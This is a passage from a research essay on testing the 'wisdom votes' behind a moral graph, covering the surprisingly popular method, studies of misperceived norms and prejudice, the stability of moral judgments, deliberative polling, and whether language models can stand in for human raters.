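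The calculation is simpler for Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and seated them in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man answered anonymously, usually on his own phone, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The team later ran two national surveys.

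| Sample of married Saudi men | Agreed | Average guess | Agreement above the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, 2017 | 87% | 63% | 24 points |
| National, 2018 | 82% | about 57% | 25 points |
| National, 2020 | 84% | 56% | 28 points |

"Yes" got more votes than predicted every time, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. In Riyadh, "no" got 13% of the votes against a predicted 37%.

Unpredicted yes-saying, or agreeing with a statement whatever it says, explains little of this gap, although it could produce one. In the 2020 survey, half of the men chose between two opposite statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one, and 82% of them were supportive, compared with 86% for the ordinary question. The men also weren't just being polite to the researchers. In the 2018 survey, one group reported only how many of three statements about the labor market they agreed with. A second group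 did the same with a list that also included the statement about women. No individual had to reveal his opinion, but the difference between the two averages showed that about 80% supported women's right to work outside the home.

The misjudgment seems to depend on men not discussing the subject. In 2020, 59% of the men said that they and their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed it. On average, guesses were 40 points too low among men who discussed it very rarely and 4 points too low among those who discussed it very often. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, since a man who thinks everyone else is conservative has a reason not to raise the subject.

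Learning the true figure changed what people did in the Riyadh experiment. The team told half of the men how many in their session had agreed, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who learned the result, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, compared with 6% of the others.

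The result also depends on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely confirmed the underestimation among both men and women. But questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns, so a high score for "should be allowed" doesn't carry over to every judgment about working mothers.

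But questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns, so a high score for "should be allowed" doesn't imply a high score for every judgment about working mothers.

Americans make a similar mistake about diversity. According to PsyPost's *Study: Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion*, participants underestimated how many people agreed with statements in favor of diversity and overestimated how many agreed with statements against it. The overestimate helps rule out the possibility that participants just failed to predict people's tendency to agree with any survey statement, which would have made them underestimate agreement with both kinds.

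None of this shows that the method can favor a minority's view over the majority's. Although the Saudi men thought their support for women's right to work was closer to a minority view, more than 80% of them held it, so an ordinary majority vote gives the same answer.

A better test would need people's predictions of how others would answer as well as their own answers, as American opinion on schools shows. In 1942, 30% of white Americans said that Black and white students should go to the same schools, rising to about 63% in 1963 and 90% in 1984. A majority vote among whites would have chosen separate schools in 1942 and shared ones two decades later. The surprisingly popular method would have chosen shared schools in 1942 if whites had predicted 20% support, and separate ones if they had predicted 40%. Without those predictions, its choice can't be determined.

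### When the hidden view is a prejudice

People also keep quiet about views that most others would condemn. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They offered each participant an extra dollar for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Half of the participants learned that the results would appear online only as percentages. The other half read a message suggesting that their names might appear next to their decisions.

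Beforehand, some participants read that Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county in the 2016 presidential election, and others read that Donald Trump won its metropolitan area. Both statements were true. The table shows how many authorized the donation.

| What participants read | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

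The news about Trump hardly changed what people did in private, but it removed their reluctance to do the same in public. The online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream* describes an earlier version of the experiment that found the same pattern before and after the election. In eight states where forecasters considered a Trump victory certain, donation rates were 54% in private and 34% in public before the vote, and 49% and 48% after it.

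The two documents contain three comparisons that look relevant to whether the prejudiced answer would have been surprisingly popular, but none of them meets the method's conditions.

| View | Measured support | Predicted support | Why the figures don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to immigration, Pittsburgh | 30% to 31% donated in private | 43% to 50% would agree with an anti-immigrant statement | Donating for a dollar differs from agreeing with a statement |
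| Muslims should not hold public office | 42% of 96 conservatives | 45% | The people guessing were a different group and weren't asked about conservatives |
| Switzerland should ban new minarets | 57.5% of Swiss respondents | 30% (median guess) | Americans did the guessing |

Taken at face value, the first two rows count against the prejudiced answer and the third counts strongly in its favor. The gap in the second row is well within the margin of error for 96 people. So these data show how the method could have endorsed xenophobia, though they don't establish that it would have.

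When people fear disapproval of a view, they keep it to themselves. Others then rarely hear it and assume that few people hold it, so it can get more anonymous votes than people predict. This would happen whether the hidden view was support for working women or dislike of immigrants. Bursztyn and colleagues label the two kinds of citizen A and B in their mathematical model for Pittsburgh. They interpret A as xenophobic and B as tolerant, but the equations would be the same if A supported women's right to work and B opposed it.

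Suppose participants who had read about Clinton's victory had predicted that 24% would donate. Donating would then be the surprisingly popular choice in private, where 30% donated, and refusing would be in public, where only 20% did. Anonymity lets Saudi men admit that they support women working, but in Pittsburgh it would help donating, the anti-immigrant answer, win.

People seem to recognize that public statements are a poor guide to private opinion. In another experiment from the appendix, Americans who opposed a ban on minarets divided $3 between themselves and a young Swiss man. They gave him $1.03 on average when they knew nothing about his views, and $0.69 when they learned that he supported a ban. If they also learned that 57.5% of Swiss respondents agreed with him, they gave $0.92, perhaps because he might have been going along with the majority. When they knew that he had answered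 anonymously, the same figure made no difference, and they gave $0.70. Historians need similar caution when they read a sermon or petition, because they can't tell how many people preached or signed to please their neighbors.

Votes and predictions alone can't distinguish a suppressed insight from a suppressed prejudice. A researcher could also check whether people with relevant experience are more likely to support the view. In Riyadh, every man who reported that his wife had been working outside the home at the time of the experiment supported women's right to do so. Their support may have come before the experience, since men who opposed women working outside the home would seldom have let their wives take such jobs. A better comparison would follow men whose wives found work for reasons unrelated to their husbands' opinions.

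### Including the minorities who lost

People who look for past moral minorities tend to think of abolitionists because the abolitionists won. Other small groups were just as certain of their moral insight. Early eugenicists saw themselves as enlightened reformers, and American states later sterilized tens of thousands of people under laws the eugenicists promoted. A method that always sided with minorities would get a perfect score on a list of abolitionists and suffragists, but it would also have sided with the eugenicists.

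Suppose a researcher collects 100 causes that had little support when they began, ten of which later won general acceptance. The table uses invented figures to compare two methods.

| | Backs among the 10 later accepted | Backs among the 90 others | Share of backed causes later accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Method 2 | 8 | 18 | 31% |

Both methods score 80% if the test includes only causes that later won acceptance. But Method 1 also backs 80% of the causes that never did, so its approval is no help in predicting which causes will succeed. Method 2 distinguishes the two groups much better, yet more than two thirds of the causes it backs still never win acceptance, because successful causes are so rare.

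The researcher should therefore choose the causes before finding out what became of them, for example by drawing petitions at random from one year's parliamentary records. The sample would include causes that failed, causes that succeeded but that people now reject, and causes that people still argue about.

Even with a fair sample of past minorities, someone has to decide which ones were right. Today's majority usually decides, so the result depends on when the test is run. Americans who wanted to ban alcohol were a minority for decades before national Prohibition began in 1920. A researcher judging them that year would have considered them vindicated, while one judging them after its repeal in 1933 would probably have called them mistaken.

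Grading moral insight this way is also somewhat circular. A method passes by picking views that later became popular, but a wisdom vote was meant to measure something other than popularity. Few people will worry about this for slavery, because the moral case against it doesn't depend on how many people accept it. The problem is greater for causes such as Prohibition, and greatest for those that are still undecided, where the method's advice would matter most.

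Some of the grading can rely on facts instead of modern moral opinion. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered evidence for the 1787 committee, used ships' muster rolls to show that it killed sailors at a high rate. A minority whose factual claims held up has at least shown that it was paying attention, although it could still have drawn the wrong moral conclusion.

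### Models trained on old texts

Since nobody can survey the Britons of 1788, some researchers have tried to build language models that imitate people from the past. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) presents 18 such models, based on nine centuries of historical text. It aims to develop AI systems that learn how moral views have changed, so that they don't entrench today's blind spots. It sets them three tasks: keeping up with values as they change, anticipating the next change, and managing the feedback that arises when people and AI systems influence each other's values.

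A researcher could give Newton's story to a language model trained on eighteenth-century text, ask whether he had become wiser, and ask how many readers would say so. The answers would be weak evidence of what Britons actually thought. Surviving books overrepresent people who could write and find a publisher, and the enslaved majority in Jamaica left very few. ProgressGym also builds its models by further training Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on old text, so they may retain some modern attitudes.

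Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in 2025, avoids that last problem because the models are trained from scratch on text written before fixed cutoff dates. The earliest cutoff is 1913, more than a century too late for the debate over the slave trade. An earlier cutoff would leave much less text to learn from.

The surprisingly popular method has a more basic problem with such models, because it needs the private opinions that people leave out of books. A model trained on what Saudi men said in public might have learned that most of them opposed women working. It would then have given the same wrong answer when asked to vote and when asked to predict the vote, so the method would have found no gap between the two.

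Using later centuries to score predictions about moral change also returns us to the problem of deciding which moral views are correct. A system can correctly predict that opinion will move towards Prohibition without showing that the move is an improvement.

Historical models may be more useful for finding forgotten causes. A researcher could use one to search the pamphlets of a single decade for moral proposals, including those that nobody took up, and add them to the sample before checking what became of them.

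## Do wisdom votes last after reflection and discussion?

Researchers can ask the same people again after a week, though they can't wait a century to see whether a moral view holds up. If a rater says one Monday that the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser, and says the opposite the next Monday without having learned anything new, neither answer was a considered judgment. An answer that stays the same proves less, because a man can say every month that women should not work outside the home without ever having examined that opinion.

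### How often do people contradict themselves?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the 60 pairs of patients appeared in all ten sessions, held over two weeks, with the patients and their details in a different order each time. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 never contradicted themselves.

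These figures make people seem more consistent than they are, because someone who tossed a coin every time would still score at least 50%. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason participants sometimes departed from their usual choice. They took longer over those answers, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They also wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal on the factors the participants cared about.

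In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The true rate may be higher, because about two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more conscientious.

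A wisdom vote judges whether a single change is a gain, which differs from choosing between two patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used a question closer to a wisdom vote, asking 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. They asked again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed so that fewer people would recognize the stories. For an average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Just over half crossed it on at least one dilemma. Sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, but Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable.

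In a large majority, people who switch in opposite directions mostly cancel out. In a small group with a narrow majority, they may not. Suppose 15 raters vote 8 to 7 for an arrow in the moral graph, and each has a 14% chance of reversing a week later. The arrow then has about a 39% chance of losing its majority. If the first vote was 12 to 3, the chance is only about 1%. (This calculation assumes that the rate for dilemmas also holds for transition stories, which nobody has measured.)

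A developer might therefore keep only the arrows whose raters stayed consistent, but this filter would again favor popular judgments. In the easy kidney pairs, more than 99% of all answers favored the same patient, so almost no one could have changed their answer. Most changes happened where people disagreed. Filtering for consistency would tend to keep arrows that nearly everyone approves and drop the contested ones, including any where a minority is persuading the rest.

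### Second thoughts or noise?

A new answer can also be an improvement, though most of the changes that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recorded look like noise. If reasons had changed participants' minds, the new answers should have lasted, but people who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first and second sessions had about five times the odds of changing sides on it again by the third. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for 19% of the changes of side. The true share may be somewhat larger, because people can forget what persuaded them.

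Keswani and colleagues found that, over the sessions, some participants relied more and more on the one feature of a patient that mattered most to them. These participants may have been working out what they believed, or they may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut. Either would lead to the same choices, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people change.

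Asking raters for their reasons helps. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about the same kind of kidney decision, in which four participants changed their view of whether some feature mattered while explaining it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then realized that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. A second vote on the astronomy story would be much more informative if the rater also explained in a sentence why it differed from the first.

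### Does a pause for thought help?

An order effect occurs when people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size among professional philosophers and other people. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this possibility in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged cases such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, or pushing a hiker into its path. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides,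 variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

The pause didn't reduce order or framing effects, and philosophers were as susceptible to them as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the study, and those who said yes were just as susceptible. So asking raters whether they made up their minds long ago isn't a good substitute for having them vote again. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, notes that later studies have confirmed the findings.

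Fifteen seconds is not much time for reflection, though participants could take longer. An order effect may also involve some reasoning. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker might condemn diverting the boxcar too, to be consistent. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people change their moral opinions in this way. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a critique of their argument, finds that they cite only three papers for this claim, all about order effects. Even if these participants were trying to be consistent, the experimenter's choice of order determined which judgment they adjusted to fit the other, so consistency didn't help them find the right one.

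MGE participants judge three stories in a row, and someone who says yes to the first may feel committed to saying yes to the others. If the software shuffled the stories, an analyst could compare how often people say yes to each story when it comes first and when it comes last.

### What does discussion change?

A person thinking alone may never come up with the best objection to their own view. In deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses it in small groups. Participants answer the same questions before and after. In 2019, about 500 American voters did this over a long weekend at an event called America in One Room, while a control group answered the questions without attending.

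The control group is essential because answers can change without any discussion. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* reports an experiment in which people judged moral dilemmas twice. In every group, participants on average rated sacrificing one person to save others as less acceptable the second time. If a researcher had held a discussion between the two sessions without a control group, they might have attributed the change to the discussion.

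*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three large deliberative polls. Many participants changed places rather than moving together, so that someone who had been more supportive than another participant ended up less supportive. People with unusual opinions tended to move towards the average, but only modestly more than people in the control groups did. Much of this moderation would therefore have happened without discussion, because an extreme answer is often partly due to chance. Disagreement sometimes grew after discussion, as it did on 9% of the questions at a 2023 event.

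In the same analysis, participants' opinions changed more when others in the discussion expressed support for a proposal, as we would expect if people were conforming. But the link was stronger when speakers justified their support well. That suggests reasons mattered too, although the arguments weren't randomly assigned, so groups that argue well may also differ in other ways.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) separates private reflection from discussion by measuring opinions three times. An AI system helped some participants reflect before they met their group. In those groups, discussion narrowed the distance between the two most extreme members by 0.56 on the study's scale, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. The overall direction of change was the same in all three conditions, so the AI system doesn't seem to have steered people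 towards a particular answer. However, group members could have moved closer together because they understood one another's reasons or just because they had become reluctant to stand out.

Other AI systems mediate the discussion itself. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, reads people's written opinions and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review of this research, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints. That is encouraging, but people can follow a majority without feeling pressured.

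*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's opinions change after a conversation with a language model with how opinions changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same topics. It includes a control condition partly because half of its twelve topics concern AI chatbots, and talking to one about anything could teach people something relevant to those topics. The comparison can show whether a chatbot shifts opinions in an unusual direction. But it assumes that participants in the deliberative polls changed their minds for good reasons. If some changed their minds to conform, a chatbot that produced the same shifts would still score well.

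We also need to know how long the changes last. In an experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with an AI system remained after one month. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI systems' effect was gone after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants in the charity experiment a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

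People who still agree with their wisdom vote after a week could easily stop agreeing with it within a few months. That wouldn't prove their original change of opinion was a mistake, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones. But a developer who trains a model on the vote would give permanent influence to an opinion the voters may no longer hold.

### What did MGE's participants learn?

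In the MGE trial, 70.3% of participants said they had learned about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for one another. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. They also ran two deliberations with equivalent samples on Polis, the website used for Collective Constitutional AI. MGE scored higher on every relevant question. Politeness alone can't explain that difference, because participants on Polis had the same reasons to be polite.

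But participants gave these reports just after a session of about 15 minutes. They spent much of it on an interview about their own values, and encountered other people's values only through short cards and GPT-4's invented narrators. A participant could have learned that some parents care about role models, respected them for it, and still voted as before. Another could have changed their vote because of the story and changed it back a few days later. Nobody voted twice on the same story, so the trial can't distinguish these cases from lasting moral learning.

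A follow-up would have been practical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also recruited through Prolific, and 356 of their 461 first-session participants came back a week later.

### Who changes sides?

Suppose 200 raters vote 140 to 60 that the narrator who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser. They then hear something about the question and vote again. The table uses invented figures to show three ways 40 of them might change sides.

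| Pattern | Leave the yes side | Join the yes side | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of each side switch | 28 | 12 | 124–76 |
| Equal numbers switch | 20 | 20 | 140–60 |
| More join the majority than leave it | 10 | 30 | 160–40 |

When 20% of each side switch, the majority shrinks only because it started with more people. This could happen if both sides heard equally persuasive arguments against their own view, or if many raters clicked at random the second time.

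Ordinary wavering should lead equal numbers of people to switch in each direction. People who waver on the second vote were also wavering on the first, so the total should stay about the same. In this row, a third of the minority switches, compared with only 14% of the majority. That difference is not evidence of conformity, because the same number of switchers is a larger share of a smaller group.

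Random wavering probably doesn't explain why 30 people switched to curiosity while only 10 switched away from it. If each of the 40 had been equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But the figures don't identify the cause. The 30 may have heard a good argument for curiosity or found out that they were outnumbered.

To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the vote count, a researcher needs another group that hears the arguments but not the count. A third group should vote again without either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which studies debates among AI agents, includes a control of this kind and another in which each agent sees only its own earlier statements. In a human study, the second control would be a group whose members write down their thoughts without hearing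 anyone else's.

Each group in the next table starts with a vote of 140 to 60. The figures are again invented, with 20% of each side switching when the arguments favor neither side.

| What raters get between the votes | Second vote if the count moves people | Second vote if the arguments do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140–60 | 140–60 |
| Arguments without the count | 124–76 | 160–40 |
| Arguments and the count | 160–40 | 160–40 |

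Only the middle row can be used to tell the two explanations apart. The last row, an ordinary discussion in which people hear the arguments and also notice how many agree, is the same in both columns. About 100 raters per group would usually be enough to tell 62% approval from 80%, but a 10-point difference would take about 300.

The arguments can also reveal the count. If a group of ten is split like the first vote, seven people argue for the change and three against, so a listener can guess which side is winning without seeing the count. The group that isn't shown the count should therefore hear the same number of arguments from each side. At the end, the researcher can ask its members to guess how the others voted. If those who guess a larger majority are more likely to join it, some of them may have inferred the count anyway.

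### A full test

The test would begin as MGE does now. Each rater reads a story about a move from discipline to curiosity, or the reversed story, and votes alone. They also give their reason in one sentence.

Each rater outside a comparison group then hears the best case against their own vote. People who hold the opposing view should write several versions and choose the strongest, because GPT-4 or a researcher might write one that is easy to dismiss. Someone who approved the move to curiosity might hear from a parent whose child loved every new subject for two weeks and finished nothing. Someone who rejected the move might hear from a parent whose strict routine worked until the child came to hate learning. Both cases should be the same length, and a random half of these raters would also see the vote count. The comparison group would vote again without hearing an opposing case.

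Everyone votes a second time and explains any change. The researcher then repeats the question after a week, to measure how much raters waver, and again after about six months, by which time most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had worn off. The narrator should have a different name each time. Some raters will drop out, so the researcher should check whether they had voted differently from those who stayed, since their absence could shift the results even if no one changed their mind.

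Recruiting 300 raters for each of three groups would be far too expensive for all 100 arrows, so a study would again have to pool results across stories, for example 20 stories with 15 raters per group for each story. A developer could reserve larger samples for the few arrows that decide which value ends up at the top.

The most convincing result would be a majority that holds after raters consider the best opposing case without seeing the vote count, and that still holds six months later. Even that majority could reflect a shared prejudice that good arguments fail to change. Researchers could check for this by asking raters to restate the opposing case in their own words and having people who hold that view judge whether the restatement is fair. For example, a rater who always votes for curiosity over discipline, but can only describe discipline as forcing children to obey, has a stable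 opinion but hasn't understood the opposing view.

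## Can language models replace the human raters?

The tests described so far need many more votes than the original trial collected. If 15 people judged a story in each direction for all 3,570 pairs of the trial's values, a study would need 107,100 votes, or 35,700 participants casting three votes each, instead of the original 500. A simulated rater, meaning a language model asked to answer as a human participant would, could judge those stories in days at a small fraction of the cost. This would be useful only if the simulated votes resemble the ones people would cast, including the votes of people who disagree with the majority.

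### The plan for a synthetic moral graph

While its paper on MGE was still a draft, the Meaning Alignment Institute listed a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its active projects. It marked the project as funded and planned to use the graph to train an open-source model. In *Wise AI*, a grant page apparently for the same work, Klingefjord promised a model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. He saw a risk that the graph would have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. His final report on the grant has two sentences, one about funding and one about where to find updates.

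The closest thing to a published result is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model released in 2024 with its training data but no paper. To make that data, the team used a chain of prompts to work out what would be wise to attend to given a user's question, then write a reply on that basis. This process generates values, but the institute's description includes no transition stories, wisdom votes or arrows. The institute later had 78 crowd workers evaluate the model's answers, but they did not evaluate any simulated votes.

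The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts up to February 2026 includes no title announcing a synthetic graph. In the latest post, *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord still wants developers to record values in a structured form that people can compare and revise, but he doesn't mention generating a graph. The team may have built one privately, but it has not published a comparison of simulated and human wisdom votes.

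The Meaning Alignment Institute built a tool that resembles a simulated rater, which it describes in its research overview *Wise AI*. A model decides which of two responses to a moral situation is wiser. The institute writes that one way of prompting GPT-4 produced a "significantly wiser chatbot", but it doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's verdicts.

### Four kinds of simulated rater

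The simplest way to simulate raters is to show a model the astronomy story and both values cards, ask whether the narrator became wiser, and repeat the same prompt a few hundred times. This approach looked promising early on, when Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. But matching averages doesn't show that a model reproduces disagreement among raters, since an average of 5 on a nine-point scale can mean that everyone chose 5, or that half chose 1 and half chose 9.

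A demographic persona adds a description of the supposed rater, such as a 45-year-old Republican mother in Ohio. A persona can also draw on an interview with a real person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions from a national survey as that person. The model matched the person's answers 85% as often as the person matched their own answers two weeks later. The figure was 71% when the model had only a demographic description.

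Later evidence is less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a persona, or "twin", of each person from their answers to a long series of earlier questions, then compared the person and the twin on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The personal detail also did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

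These two studies measure different things. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everyone matches 70% of them but can't predict who will say no. A high matching rate therefore doesn't show that a model can identify the dissenters, whereas a correlation would reveal that failure. Interviews still clearly added something in the earlier study, since they beat demographic descriptions.

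Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on real survey answers. Of the four approaches, this one targets the spread of opinion most directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models to predict how answers were spread within each group. This cut the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and predictions also improved for surveys and groups outside the training data.

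*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small open language models to predict which of two patients a person would choose to receive a kidney. Each of 132 people had made 40 such choices. The models learned from each person's first 30 choices and then predicted the last ten. Fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a simple statistical model that does not process language, got 78%. No method could predict these choices perfectly, because people contradict themselves on such questions.

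In another version, people could also choose to flip a coin. None of the models chose the coin before fine-tuning, but afterwards they chose it often. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A simulated crowd can therefore show a realistic amount of hesitation overall, but in the wrong cases.

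MGE already interviews its participants, so a developer could build a persona from each of the trial's transcripts and check whether it predicts that participant's three votes. The developer should compare the personas' accuracy with that of a rule that always predicts the majority's vote on each story. If the personas are no more accurate than that rule, they add no information about individual participants.

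### How a 70/30 split becomes 100/0

Suppose 70% of people say that the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser, and a model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the software draws each answer at random using that probability, 1,000 simulated raters will split roughly 700 to 300. If it always picks the most likely answer instead, all 1,000 will say yes.

Many systems use a setting between these extremes, called the temperature. If p is the model's probability of yes, a temperature of T changes the odds from p/(1 − p) to

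[p/(1 − p)]^(1/T)

| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of 1 preserves the model's own probabilities, but these may already be far from 70 and 30. Models learn first by predicting huge amounts of text, which overrepresents people who write a lot and opinions that writers like to repeat. Developers then tune the model towards answers that people approve of. In a standard form of this training, the best possible result multiplies the original odds of yes over no by

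exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is how much higher yes scores than no, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its original behavior. If 70% of the people who rate answers prefer yes, the usual scoring method gives a Δr of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a β of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, a model that started at 70% yes ends at more than 99%. That may be fine for an assistant, which should usually give the reply most people like, but it makes the model a poor substitute for a crowd.

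The kidney experiments suggest that the problem arises before the software selects an answer. Dickerson and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and asked eight models to choose between patients in 14 pairs, 60 times each. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.

Personas don't reliably fix this, and they can push the total the other way. Suppose 60% of raters are parents, 90% of parents approve of the astronomy story, and 40% of the other raters do. Overall approval is 70%. If each simulated rater gives the most likely answer for its persona, every parent approves and no one else does, so approval drops to 60%. That total looks plausible, but it leaves out the parents who disapproved, some of whom may have tried what the story recommends.

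Under MGE's simple majority rule, 70% and 100% approval produce the same arrow. Losing the spread of human answers does more harm when people split 52 to 48, because the model raters then make a near tie look like complete agreement. MGE's stricter rule, which discards evenly spread answers, would have nothing to discard.

### Simulated and human answers to moral questions

A model's most likely answer isn't always the one most people give. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with Americans on realistic dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", which people didn't, so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. A model with this bias might answer "no" to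 both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?"

Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, and the results suggested that the biases come from turning a model into a chatbot.

Human raters tend to have the opposite bias, acquiescence, which makes them say yes too often. A researcher who tested the astronomy story on simulated raters might find little automatic approval and wrongly conclude that the study doesn't need a reversed story. Omission bias could also affect particular pairs. For example, simulated raters might choose a value about letting a child be bored over one about stepping in more often than human raters would. Cheung and colleagues didn't test judgments of whether a person became wiser, so the size of either effect on wisdom votes is unknown.

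The kidney study shows where simulation works. On pairs that nearly all people decided the same way, the models reliably chose the patient those people chose. When 289 people and a set of models compared eight types of patient, every model also agreed with the people about which two types should have the highest priority and which two the lowest.

Some pairs of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study of repeated choices divided people. In several of these cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had turned down. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. Replacing people with a model can therefore turn a 70/30 split into 0/100. Some models also based every choice on one feature. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health or drinking habits,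 while people sometimes made exceptions.

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models choose a coin flip in the 14 original pairs. People used this option throughout, but the models rarely did. They also rarely chose the alternatives that the researchers put in its place, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney. The newest model in these comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025, so later models might do better. But although simulated votes are accurate on easy values, a developer can't assume that they are accurate on contested ones, which are the values a developer most needs to ask people about.

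### Do simulated raters capture different cultures?

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, report one of the more favorable results for simulation, on a task close to reading a transition story. They recruited readers from 14 language-country pairs to read short summaries of 14 novels and write the moral of each. They then asked models to answer as native speakers from the same countries. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were more similar to a human reader's moral than the morals of two readers of the same language were to each other. People who compared the morals also preferred the models' versions.

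However, a middling answer does well on this kind of test. If two readers' answers lie at 0 and 10 on a line, an answer at 5 is closer to each of them than they are to one another. Wu and Piper offer a similar explanation, that the large models approximate the center of the human answers. The morals the models gave varied much less between languages than people's did and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. People's morals also differed only modestly between languages. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their morals from different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those from the same language scored 0.011 higher.

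Wu and Piper asked participants not to use AI, but still discarded about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like a model's output. They had recruited on Prolific, as the MGE trial did in 2023. A new trial would have to check that its human raters weren't using AI to answer.

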